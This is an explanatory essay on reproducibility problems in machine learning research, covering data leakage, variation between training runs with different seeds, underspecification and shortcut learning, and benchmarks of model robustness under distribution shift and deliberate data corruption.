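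Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. But some entries may be too high. The list counts 48 affected studies from the review by Christodoulou and colleagues, but the test procedure in those studies was either flawed or unclear. A 2022 draft by Kapoor and Narayanan counted all 62 studies in a radiology review as affected, while the current list counts 16. The total also can't be converted into a rate for science as a whole, because the list includes only papers that reported leakage.

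Leakage is not specific to deep learning, and the list covers all kinds of machine learning. It also occurs in papers in prestigious journals. In 2023, AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* noted that researchers had just found leakage in a 2020 cancer paper in Nature that had more than 600 citations.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan then reran a set of studies on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had begun to make these predictions from features such as national income and poverty rates, and some reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. The complex models were mostly ensembles of decision trees, not deep networks.

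Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, had separate test data and shared complete data and code. They found errors in four of the 12, the only four that claimed complex models outperformed logistic regression. One paper had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a data set with filled-in values, and the fourth had used features that were proxies for the outcome.

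With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four cases. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. According to *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a blog post on an early version of this work, the corrected models also did not beat a rule that predicts war wherever there was war the year before.

According to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Reviewers who don't look at the code will therefore miss this kind of leakage.

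Separately, nine of the 12 papers compared models without a significance test or any measure of uncertainty. One of them had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data and reported an AUC of 0.85, for which Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

### Which models gain most from a leak

Leakage affected the logistic regressions in the civil war studies too. Kapoor and Narayanan say the complex models gained more from it because they overfit more easily to spurious patterns, the same mechanism as in the diabetes example.

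Ozkat (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Machine Learning and Deep Learning Benchmarking of Food Antioxidant Capacity Prediction*, measured how much several kinds of model gained from duplicate records. The models predicted the measured antioxidant content of 3,135 foods from each food's description and category. About 39% of the records share a product name with another. Tomato juice, for example, appears eleven times. Ozkat tested each model on a random split and on a split that kept all records with the same name on the same side.

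The random split made models that memorize their examples look more accurate than they were. A nearest-neighbors method, which looks up the most similar foods, did much better than using the median for each category, but a program that only looked up identical names achieved 45% of that improvement. A random forest also benefited from the random split, but a neural network with one hidden layer did not, even though it used the same word counts as the nearest-neighbors method. A flexible model can therefore exploit a leak, but whether it does depends on the method and the data.

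On the stricter split, ridge regression explained 67% of the variation and beat both deep networks. A simple average of eight models, including the deep ones, explained 68%.

### Checklists

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a model info sheet with 21 questions. The answers should explain why the test data had no influence on training, why each feature is legitimate, and why the test data represent the population that the scientific claim is about. *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and 17 colleagues, presents REFORMS, a separate checklist that covers reporting more broadly. Under one of its first items, a team would have to justify using machine learning at all.

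There is little evidence that such forms work. Kapoor and Narayanan tried the info sheet on the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak. But they already knew where the errors were, and the original researchers might have filled it in with confident wrong answers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that subtle leaks may go unnoticed when neither researchers nor reviewers know machine learning well.

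Experience with earlier guidelines is also discouraging. Medicine has had TRIPOD, a reporting standard for prediction models, since 2015, but 45% of the 2016 and 2017 studies that Christodoulou and colleagues examined did not make clear how they had handled missing data. Some researchers may have written their papers before the standard was widely known, but Christodoulou and colleagues say that reporting improves slowly even over longer periods.

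McGreivy and Hakim would rather change the incentives. They suggest that journals accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results, and that funders pay scientists to set public challenges like the CASP protein contest, where researchers cannot choose a weak method for comparison.

### What the rates leave open

McGreivy and Hakim found that 79% of papers on fluid equations used a weak baseline, but we don't know how most of those networks would do against a strong one. Three of the ten networks they retested kept some advantage. They chose mainly highly cited papers on simple geometries, so the proportion might not hold for the other 66 papers.

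Averaging published scores doesn't solve the problem either. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) combines 104 results from 30 clinical reviews and studies. Typical scores are 0.78–0.80 for logistic regression, 0.83–0.87 for boosted trees and 0.84–0.88 for neural networks. But the diseases, sample sizes, features and tests all differ between studies, so these scores don't isolate the effect of model type. For example, teams with more data may choose more complex models.

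Comparing the methods fairly requires running them on the same data with equal care, as Christodoulou and colleagues also recommend. Reviews also lag behind the methods. The search for the 2019 review ended in August 2017, years before the first foundation model for tables, so the review is not evidence about whether such a model would now beat logistic regression on the same patients.

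## What happens when the same model is trained again

Even a fair comparison on the same data can come out differently when someone repeats it, because training a neural network involves chance. Whether a result holds up can mean three things:

- Does the same code, run on the same data, give the same numbers?
- Does training again with different random choices give a similar score?
- Does an independent team reach the same conclusion?

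*Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (Afzaal, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division and notes that the field has no agreed definitions. A paper can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a program that always makes the same random choices will give the same score every time, even if that score was lucky.

### Where chance enters

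A training program gives the network small random starting weights and shuffles the examples. It often uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. All these choices come from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Fixing the seed makes the choices repeatable and takes no extra computation.

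Rounding is harder to control. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the order in which it combines the parts can change from run to run. Training magnifies these differences because each update builds on the last. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing one weight by the smallest amount the machine could represent changed performance substantially. In another, hardware and software effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, and accuracy on a single category by up to 52.4%.

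PyTorch and a similar library, TensorFlow, have settings that force the GPU to use repeatable operations, which are usually slower. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) reports slowdowns for a related problem, making a trained language model answer identically every time. One method produced 1,000 identical outputs but slowed the model by about 61.5%, and later work cut the slowdown to about 34%. Hatta also notes that PyTorch's settings generally don't guarantee identical results on a different type of GPU or in a different version of the library.

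Fixing only some of the sources of randomness barely reduces the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a small language model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the order of the text varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Five runs per condition give rough estimates, but either source alone evidently produced most of the spread.

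### Models with one best answer

Logistic regression mostly avoids this variation between training runs. Its loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so any solver that reaches that point returns the same model wherever it starts. The exceptions are data with redundant columns and data in which some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly. A small penalty on large weights fixes both. Linear regression works the same way. A deep network's loss has many low points that correspond to different models, and the random choices in training determine which one it finds.

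The search for the best split in a boosted tree involves no chance, but users often train each tree on a random sample of rows or columns. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukemia detection, trained each of three deep networks with three seeds. It ran LightGBM and a support vector machine only once, because those two methods produce the same model every time if the inputs and random state are fixed.

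Logistic regression's advantage applies only to the fitting. If we drew a different 512 of the Pima women for training, its weights would change too. Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues measured this kind of variation in 2021 and found that the random choice of examples caused more variation than a network's initial weights did.

### A hundred runs of each model

The best-known early example came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained the same program ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed significantly. In 2017, Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych used many seeds to rerun two systems for finding names in text, which had published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. The system with the lower published score did better.

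Coakley and Gundersen's study, from October 2026, is much larger. They ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 training runs, while holding the data split, settings, software and hardware fixed. The models were image classifiers and time series forecasters. These are some of the results for images, with accuracy in percent:

| Model and images | Average | Standard deviation | Best minus worst |
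|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 93.56 | 0.17 | 1.03 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 67.94 | 1.41 | 6.58 |
| ResNet101, Oxford Flowers | 81.00 | 1.78 | 9.02 |
| ViT-B, Oxford Flowers | 63.74 | 1.16 | 6.18 |
| ViT-B, Oxford Flowers, pre-trained | 99.56 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

ViT-B is a transformer for images. A smaller version, ViT-S, averaged 63.59% accuracy on the flower images, with about the same spread across training runs as ViT-B. If a team trained each model once, the one with the lower average would score higher about 46% of the time. Pre-training on other images nearly removed the spread, partly because accuracy was so close to 100% that it had little room to vary.

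Among the forecasting models, the spread between runs depended heavily on the design. On one set of hourly readings from an electrical transformer, Autoformer, a transformer network, had an average error of 0.458, with a gap of 0.064 between its best and worst runs. For iTransformer, a later design, the gap was 0.004. Coakley and Gundersen also counted unusually bad runs, defined by how far they fell outside the middle half of results for that model. They found 2.83 per hundred runs for forecasting, compared with 1.0 for image classification.

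In the forecasters' own tables, just over half of the bad runs (135 of 266) came from NLinear, a version of the one-layer model that Zeng and colleagues tested against transformers. This seems to contradict the claim that linear models retrain to the same answer. Part of the explanation is that the count is relative, so even tiny deviations count as bad runs when a model's results are very consistent. The gap between NLinear's best and worst results was smaller than Autoformer's in 23 of 24 tests.

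Unfinished training probably explains the rest of the variation between runs. Coakley and Gundersen attribute it to the lack of safeguards designed for time series, but another of their experiments suggests this simpler cause. When they kept training NLinear on the electrical readings, the gap between its best and worst runs shrank from 0.035 after two passes through the data to 0.0008 after ten, the smallest gap of the four models. We should expect this if every run is heading for the same lowest point. In the main experiments, training stopped early once progress on held-back data stalled, so some runs may have stopped before reaching that point. Autoformer's gap, by contrast, grew from 0.088 after one pass to 0.269 after ten.

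The study included no logistic regression or boosted trees and varied only the seed, so it can't show how deep networks compare with those methods or how much results vary between laboratories. The seed doesn't always matter much. In *Eddeep* (2026), on correcting brain scans, six runs of a network reached nearly the same final loss, although one took 47 passes through the data to start improving and most of the others took 4 to 12. Other properties can vary far more than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares a 0.5-point gap in ImageNet accuracy across 50 seeds with an 83-point gap across ten seeds in a measure of whether a model provably keeps its answer when its input changes slightly.

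### The best of ten runs

Suppose two methods are identical, and each scores 80.0% on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. One team trains its method ten times and reports the best run. It trains the baseline once. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of $K$ runs is

$$80.0 + 0.5\,c_K,$$

where $c_K$ is the average size of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve.

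| Runs | $c_K$ | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 80.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 80.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 81.3% |

The team would report a gain of about 0.8 points that came only from a lucky seed. Another team that ran the same code with a new seed should expect to get 80.0% and might suspect a mistake. The lucky run would probably do no better than other runs on fresh test data. *On the Extreme Variance* cites an image experiment in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on a second.

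Unequal tuning has a similar effect. If the team tries 100 settings for its network and five for the baseline, and the settings make no real difference, the network still gains an advantage of about 0.7 points when the team picks each method's best setting on the test data. If the settings instead differ in true performance, with a standard deviation of one point, and the team can identify the best ones using separate data, the gap would be about 1.3 points and would persist on new data. The network would then beat the baseline as tuned, but the claim that it is the better method would still be false, because trying 100 settings for the baseline would close the gap.

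The remedy is to try equally hard on both methods and average several runs of each. With $n$ runs each and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a true gap of $d$ to be twice that, we need

$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, four runs of each model are enough to detect a gap of 0.8 points, but a gap of 0.2 needs 50. Nobody knows how many published gains come from picking the best run, because researchers rarely report how many runs they discarded. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) list picking the best run as one possible reason that some results cannot be reproduced.

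The usual error bars reflect the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with different seeds and found that training caused about twice as much variation as the limited number of questions did. A small gain can still be real. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compares two designs for robot control whose average scores differed by 1.1 points, less than the standard deviation of either. But the same design scored higher with all five seeds, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The two designs' scores rose and fell together from seed to seed, which made the small difference easier to detect.

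### Who shares code

Hicsonmez and colleagues used a language model to look for code in papers at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. By their count, the share of papers with usable code at the four conferences held every year rose from 38.5% in 2021 to 48.4% in 2024. In 2025, the share with any code at these four fell only to 47.8%, though they describe the decline as marked. The share with training code, which other researchers need to repeat the training, fell more, from 44.9% in 2024 to 39.7% in 2025.

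Estimates of the share of papers with code vary widely, even for the same conference. For NeurIPS 2025, the share is 49% by Hicsonmez and colleagues' figures, 77% of 687 papers in *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), and 87% of 100 papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues). Salunkhe and colleagues also counted code in supplementary files and left out papers that their program couldn't fully verify, while Iversen and colleagues sampled only papers with experiments. About 2,000 of the 5,000 links that Hicsonmez and colleagues' model classified as code didn't lead to a repository they could download.

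Only 33% of the papers Salunkhe and colleagues examined came with code, data and trained weights together. Iversen and colleagues had a language model trace the results of 100 papers back to their code. The model found the code behind every traced result in only 8 papers. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and mismatches between the paper's description and what the code does. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these reports and judged 1.7% wrong and about 8% trivial.

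NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. It now includes a question on whether a paper provides its data and code with enough instructions to reproduce the main results, and authors can answer no. Under the guidelines, reprinted in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), reviewers cannot reject a paper for leaving out code unless the code is central to its contribution. Iversen and colleagues say that people rarely check the answers against the code.

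The checklist may still have changed habits. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026) cites a finding that over 75% of NeurIPS submissions included reproducibility materials when the checklist prompted them, and that papers with higher checklist scores were more likely to be accepted. The link between scores and acceptance is a correlation, and more careful researchers probably do better on both. Few venues go as far as VLDB, a database conference that requires code. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest a less demanding rule, that researchers submit their training logs and their model's predictions so that a reviewer can recalculate the scores. In their small trial, this took reviewers between five minutes and an hour.

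### When another team tries

In the best-known replication effort, published in 2019, Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods in 255 machine learning papers without looking at the original code. He counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). The rate rose to 85% when the original researchers helped, which suggests that many of the failures came from missing details rather than false results.

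AI agents now make such attempts possible on a larger scale. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when code, data and weights were available. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and 15% when it also had to write the code. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so these rates probably reflect weaknesses in the agents more than in the papers.

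In a 2026 event run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from the ICML conference. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, they fully reproduced 266 papers, and 23% of papers had at least one claim falsified or contested. In 242 cases, independent teams reached conflicting results on the same paper. Some of the supposed falsifications were wrong, so failed replications need checking too.

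### How much better engineering can fix

Some researchers think irreproducibility is mostly a solvable engineering problem. Hatta cites an argument from the Software Engineering Institute, an American research center, that the randomness of machine learning is largely a myth, and that controlling seeds and parallel processing reduces it to a list of well-understood problems. He also cites a 2022 study that recorded and replayed the sources of randomness to reproduce seven deep learning models exactly, including a commercial one. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, argue that more rigorous software engineering would make earlier work easier to verify.

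Momeni and colleagues tested part of this idea by observing 47 sessions in which people tried to run published methods. Participants succeeded most often and worked fastest when they had improved instructions and a ready-made software environment. The methods differed between conditions, so the comparison is not a proper experiment, but installation problems plausibly cause many attempts to fail.

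Current practice falls far short of this standard. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) altered research code by changing a seed, loosening a software version requirement, or changing how the program split the data. The projects' automatic checks caught 2 of 23 changes, both to software versions. The checks mostly confirm that the code runs. A test that detects a change in how the data are split would be desirable, though one that fails whenever the seed changes might not be.

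The engineering view is convincing about getting the same numbers from the same code. Exact repetition also helps find bugs, since a programmer can rerun a failure. But a repeatable run can still be the best of ten, and deterministic settings don't show the results of the other nine. Measuring the variation between runs requires training the model several times, which almost no one can afford for the largest language models. A team fitting a small network to a few thousand patient records can usually afford ten runs and can report them all.

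## Stress tests: models with equal test scores that fail differently

Models from ten runs of the same training program may behave differently on new kinds of data even if their test scores are nearly identical. Researchers look for these differences with stress tests, which measure a model on deliberately altered inputs, such as blurred photographs, or on data from people unlike those in the training set.

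### Many perfect answers

Suppose a hospital stores each patient's lab reading in two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the outcome to predict is simply $x_1$. In the training data the two columns are always equal, so every prediction of the form

$$\hat{y}=(1-w)\,x_1+w\,x_2$$

is perfect, whatever the value of $w$. At another hospital, the second column holds something unrelated. If the columns there are independent and each has a variance of 1, the error of a prediction is $w(x_1-x_2)$, and its mean square is $2w^2$. That is 0 when $w=0$, 0.5 when $w=0.5$ and 2 when $w=1$. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1, so a model that relies entirely on the second column is worse than one that learned nothing.

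The random starting weights determine which of these models training returns. Because the columns are equal in the training data, gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, so $w=0.3$ and the error at the second hospital is 0.18. Swapping the starting weights gives $w=0.7$ and an error of 0.98. Both models have a perfect test score at the first hospital.

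Testing on a million more patients from the first hospital would not distinguish these models, but testing on one patient whose two readings differ would. With a small penalty on large weights, training always returns $w=0.5$, but the error at the second hospital is then 0.5. Averaging the predictions of many models trained with different seeds also gives a $w$ of about 0.5.

A machine learning problem is underspecified when training can produce many models that have equal test scores but fail differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study how such models behave on data unlike the training data. Researchers who work on Rashomon sets also start from many equally good models, but they look for a simple one among them.

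The model in the example is linear, and two of the paper's cases involve no neural network either. One is a standard model of epidemics, in which each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day for an average of $D$ days. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, $\beta-1/D$. A rate of 0.2 per day fits both a disease with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$, in which about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and one with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$, in which the peak is under 5%. The two forecasts match until few enough people remain uninfected to slow the spread.

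The other case uses real data from genetics, where traits are predicted with a weighted sum of genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so geneticists usually pick one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such sums to predict pressure inside the eye, each with different picks, from the records of mostly British volunteers. The sums predicted about equally well for other British volunteers, but their accuracy varied far more among non-British ones. A sum's accuracy in one group was almost unrelated to its accuracy in the other (rank correlation 0.135), and the sum built with the standard picking rule did no better than the rest.

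### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same deep network several times, changing little besides the random seed, and ran stress tests on every copy. In their largest test, which used photographs, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network that its developers had pre-trained on about 300 million other images. The stress tests used ObjectNet, a set of pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions and places, and corrupted copies of the ImageNet test photographs. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

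| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50 runs would typically score about 11 points apart, though the same runs scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. A run's score on ordinary photographs also did little to predict its score on corrupted ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different predictions for 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

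However, most of the accuracy loss was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered every ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 50 points on average, far more than the spread between seeds, and at about 20% accuracy none of them would be usable. The larger pre-trained network held up much better on every test. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the seed is only one of many arbitrary choices in training, so changing it alone probably understates how differently models with equal test scores can fail.

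The results from medical images are less clear. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera not in the training data than on the ordinary test set. The smaller number of pictures (287 against 3,712) does not easily explain the gap. Two copies also gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but markedly different ones for the new camera. D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten copies of a skin condition classifier, checking whether accuracy varied between copies more than chance would explain within each of four skin types. It did for one type, with a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence when there are four tests.

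Researchers pre-trained BERT, a 2018 language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task. On one task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 models got 96.0% to 96.5% of the ordinary test cases right. The stress test used sentences in which the grammar settles the answer but a stereotype about occupations might mislead the model. For each model, the researchers measured the correlation between its tendency to link an occupation with "she" rather than "he" and the actual share of women in that occupation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. They were not consistently stronger or weaker in models with higher test scores, so a model didn't need to rely on the stereotype to be accurate.

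D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a network that predicts whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using the health records of 703,782 patients. The versions had different random seeds and used three network designs, but their test scores were close, from 34.6 to 36.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Hospital staff usually take blood in the morning and order extra tests at other hours for patients who need closer monitoring. The timing of a test is therefore informative, but it reflects hospital routine, which can differ elsewhere or change. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on kidney injury, the scores fell and varied more between versions. In two versions that differed only in seed, these changes reversed many decisions, mostly for different patients in each version.

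In a preliminary trial, a network trained without the time of day scored just as well on the ordinary test. The hospital could therefore remove that dependence without lowering test accuracy, but only if someone checked for it.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularized the term "shortcut learning" in 2020. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which birds mostly appear in natural surroundings and cars in cities. A network can label most of these pictures correctly from the background alone, but it will then mislabel a bird in a street. Nothing in the pictures shows that the label refers to the bird's shape, and for other tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs, color or texture may be the right feature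 to use.

Some networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays also learned shortcuts. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found that such networks relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers on the films, and did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. One cause was that images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, so anything that identified the collection also predicted the diagnosis.

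D'Amour and colleagues separate two reasons why a model may use a shortcut. Sometimes the shortcut holds information that the legitimate features lack. For example, dermatologists draw ink marks around lesions that worry them, and one skin cancer network relied heavily on those marks. The most accurate model on such data must use the ink, so every run will share the fault, and only different data or a deliberate restriction will remove it. In other cases, such as the bird photographs, the legitimate features are sufficient, and training could have returned a model that didn't use the shortcut. Retraining helps to tell the two cases apart, because copies that fail in different ways suggest that the shortcut was avoidable.

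Networks may be prone to shortcuts because of simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If a green background gives the right label for 95% of the photographs, a network that learns this early gets only the other 5% wrong, which leaves few errors to drive further training. The same tendency helps when the simple pattern is the real one, and Goldblum and colleagues credited it for networks' good predictions on many kinds of data.

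Teney and colleagues search for the neglected patterns by training several models together and penalizing them for being alike. They look at each model's input gradient, the list of numbers that shows how its output would change with each input. In the two-column example, the gradient is $(1,0)$ for the model with $w=0$ and $(0,1)$ for the model with $w=1$. These are perpendicular, so the models rely on entirely different inputs. The penalty for a pair of models is

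$$\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their gradients, so it is zero for perpendicular gradients and 1 for parallel ones. A further penalty keeps the gradients to directions in which natural images really vary, since the models could otherwise differ only in their response to meaningless pixel patterns.

On questions about pictures, this method produced models that gave identical answers for most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the image. Some of these models did better on shifted data than a model trained as usual. But the method can only supply candidates, and because their ordinary test scores are the same, choosing among them requires some shifted examples or an expert's knowledge of the task.

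Adversarial examples are an extreme stress test, because an attacker searches for the small change that does the most damage. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simple network whose first layer stays at its random starting weights, and found that each random draw has its own weak direction. A small shift chosen against one draw roughly tripled its error but barely affected another draw with the same test score. The share of answers that provably survive small changes can also depend heavily on the seed, as the 2026 study of certified robustness found. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on tabular data that alters the labeled rows in ways that cancel out in a ridge regression's weighted sum, so the regression's predictions stay the same. The attack lowered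 the accuracy of TabPFN version 2 by 4.7 points. Because the researchers designed it to leave ridge regression unharmed, this result shows only that TabPFN depends on information the linear model ignores.

### Using outside knowledge to choose

When many models score equally well, a team can choose among them using knowledge that isn't in the data. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tried this with models that predicted ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Their main model, XGBoost, had an AUC of 0.77, but its predictions changed erratically as the disease got worse. With everything else held equal, it sometimes predicted higher survival for a more advanced tumor stage. A small neural network trained on the same records also broke the expected pattern, but in a different way.

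Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, including age, tumor stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood, for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival. They then retrained XGBoost with that rule built in. The AUC was still 0.77, and the erratic patterns were gone.

They repeated the comparison on training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples of each size. The rule improved accuracy with 100 or 200 patients but did not affect it with more. The two models' predictions grew closer as the samples grew, but they still differed at 8,000 patients, so more data from the same source had not settled which behavior was right. The data did rule out some behaviors, because rules that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge reduced accuracy.

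The researchers also showed six clinicians explanations of both models' predictions for individual patients, without saying which was which, and asked them to choose the better one. The further apart the two explanations were, the more often the clinicians chose the model with the rule (the odds rose by about a third for each unit of distance). The study shows that equal scores can hide medically implausible behavior. It didn't test either model on patients from another period or another database, so it doesn't show that the corrected model would predict better in a new place. The clinicians may also be wrong in some cases. If surgeons operate on advanced cancers only in men who are otherwise healthy, for example, survival in the records could really be higher for some worse stages.

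Banks have a related problem, since they may need to tell a rejected applicant why. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial data sets, changing only the starting weights. Explanations for the same decision can differ, or even contradict each other, between networks that predict about equally well. Averaging several networks made the explanations more consistent, but as in the two-column example, a consistent explanation may still be wrong.

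### Whether simpler models hold up better

The fourth step in the critics' argument is that deep networks are more fragile than simpler models. To test this, researchers have to decide what counts as robust. A trivial predictor that ignores its inputs loses no accuracy when they are corrupted, so a small loss is not an advantage in itself. A hospital would usually care more about which model is more accurate after the inputs change.

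The broadest test on tables is TableShift, described in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023). It has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, in which models are trained on some groups of people and tested on others. The groups differ by race in the diabetes task, for example, and by region in one predicting who votes. The researchers compared 19 methods, including three kinds of boosted trees, a plain neural network, five networks designed for tables, and various methods meant to withstand distribution shift. They tried 100 settings for each method.

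Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which even the best boosted trees lost accuracy after the shift. The losses ranged from 1.3 points in predicting income in other regions to 34.5 points in predicting whether students at other schools would answer their next question correctly. No method consistently beat boosted trees before or after the shift, even though the choice of tasks, if anything, put the trees at a disadvantage.

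Accuracy before and after a shift tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving a model's ordinary accuracy is likely to improve its accuracy after a shift. If the correlation holds among methods on a single task, it contradicts the critics' claim, because the more accurate model would usually stay ahead. But the figure pools tasks of very different difficulty. A task that is easy in one region is probably easy in another for every method, and this alone would produce a strong correlation. The seed experiments show that the link can almost vanish among models with nearly equal scores. A five-point gap in ordinary accuracy is therefore some reason to expect the better model to stay ahead, but a gap of a tenth of a point is not.

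The size of the loss depended mainly on how much the share of positive cases changed. Such a change can lower accuracy even if the model still recognizes positive and negative cases at the same rates. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of people with a disease and 90% of people without it. If 10% of the population has the disease, its accuracy is $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.9=89\%$. If half has it, accuracy is 85%. The same would happen to a logistic regression with the same two rates.

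The methods designed to withstand shifts narrowed the gap between the two scores, but mostly by lowering accuracy before the shift. In the prostate cancer study, by contrast, a restriction did not reduce performance, probably because the clinicians' rule was based on specific knowledge about the disease, while the general-purpose methods have to infer from the training groups what will stay the same.

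Gardner and colleagues tested no linear model, so TableShift compares deep networks with boosted trees, which are conventional but not simple. It also predates the best foundation models for tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests several of these, including versions of TabPFN and TabICL, on three TableShift tasks. All of their scores fell after the shift, by 0.003 to 0.060, and scores before and after the shift were still linked. Three tasks are too few to support the study's suggestion that such models suit high-stakes uses with large shifts, and in the much larger BeyondArena, foundation models were weaker on unseen groups.

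### Corrupting the data on purpose

Biloš and colleagues compared TabPFN version 2 with XGBoost on 49 classification data sets under eight kinds of corruption. They designed several of these to exploit how foundation models work. For example, TabPFN predicts through something close to a weighted vote of the labeled rows, so they changed the labels of the rows most likely to influence many votes. They trained XGBoost from scratch on the same corrupted rows. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

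| Corruption | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| Add noisy rows, half as many as the real ones | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| Switch the labels of the most central rows | 82.8 | 78.2 |
| Add a wrongly labeled row at the center of a class | 85.5 | 82.7 |
| Switch labels near the boundary between classes | 84.3 | 81.9 |
| Replace values with their cube roots | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| Apply a soft exponential curve to the values (48 data sets) | 81.0 | 79.6 |
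| Replace values with their ranks in the column | 75.6 | 73.7 |
| Shrink the main directions of variation tenfold and stretch the rest | 79.6 | 75.8 |

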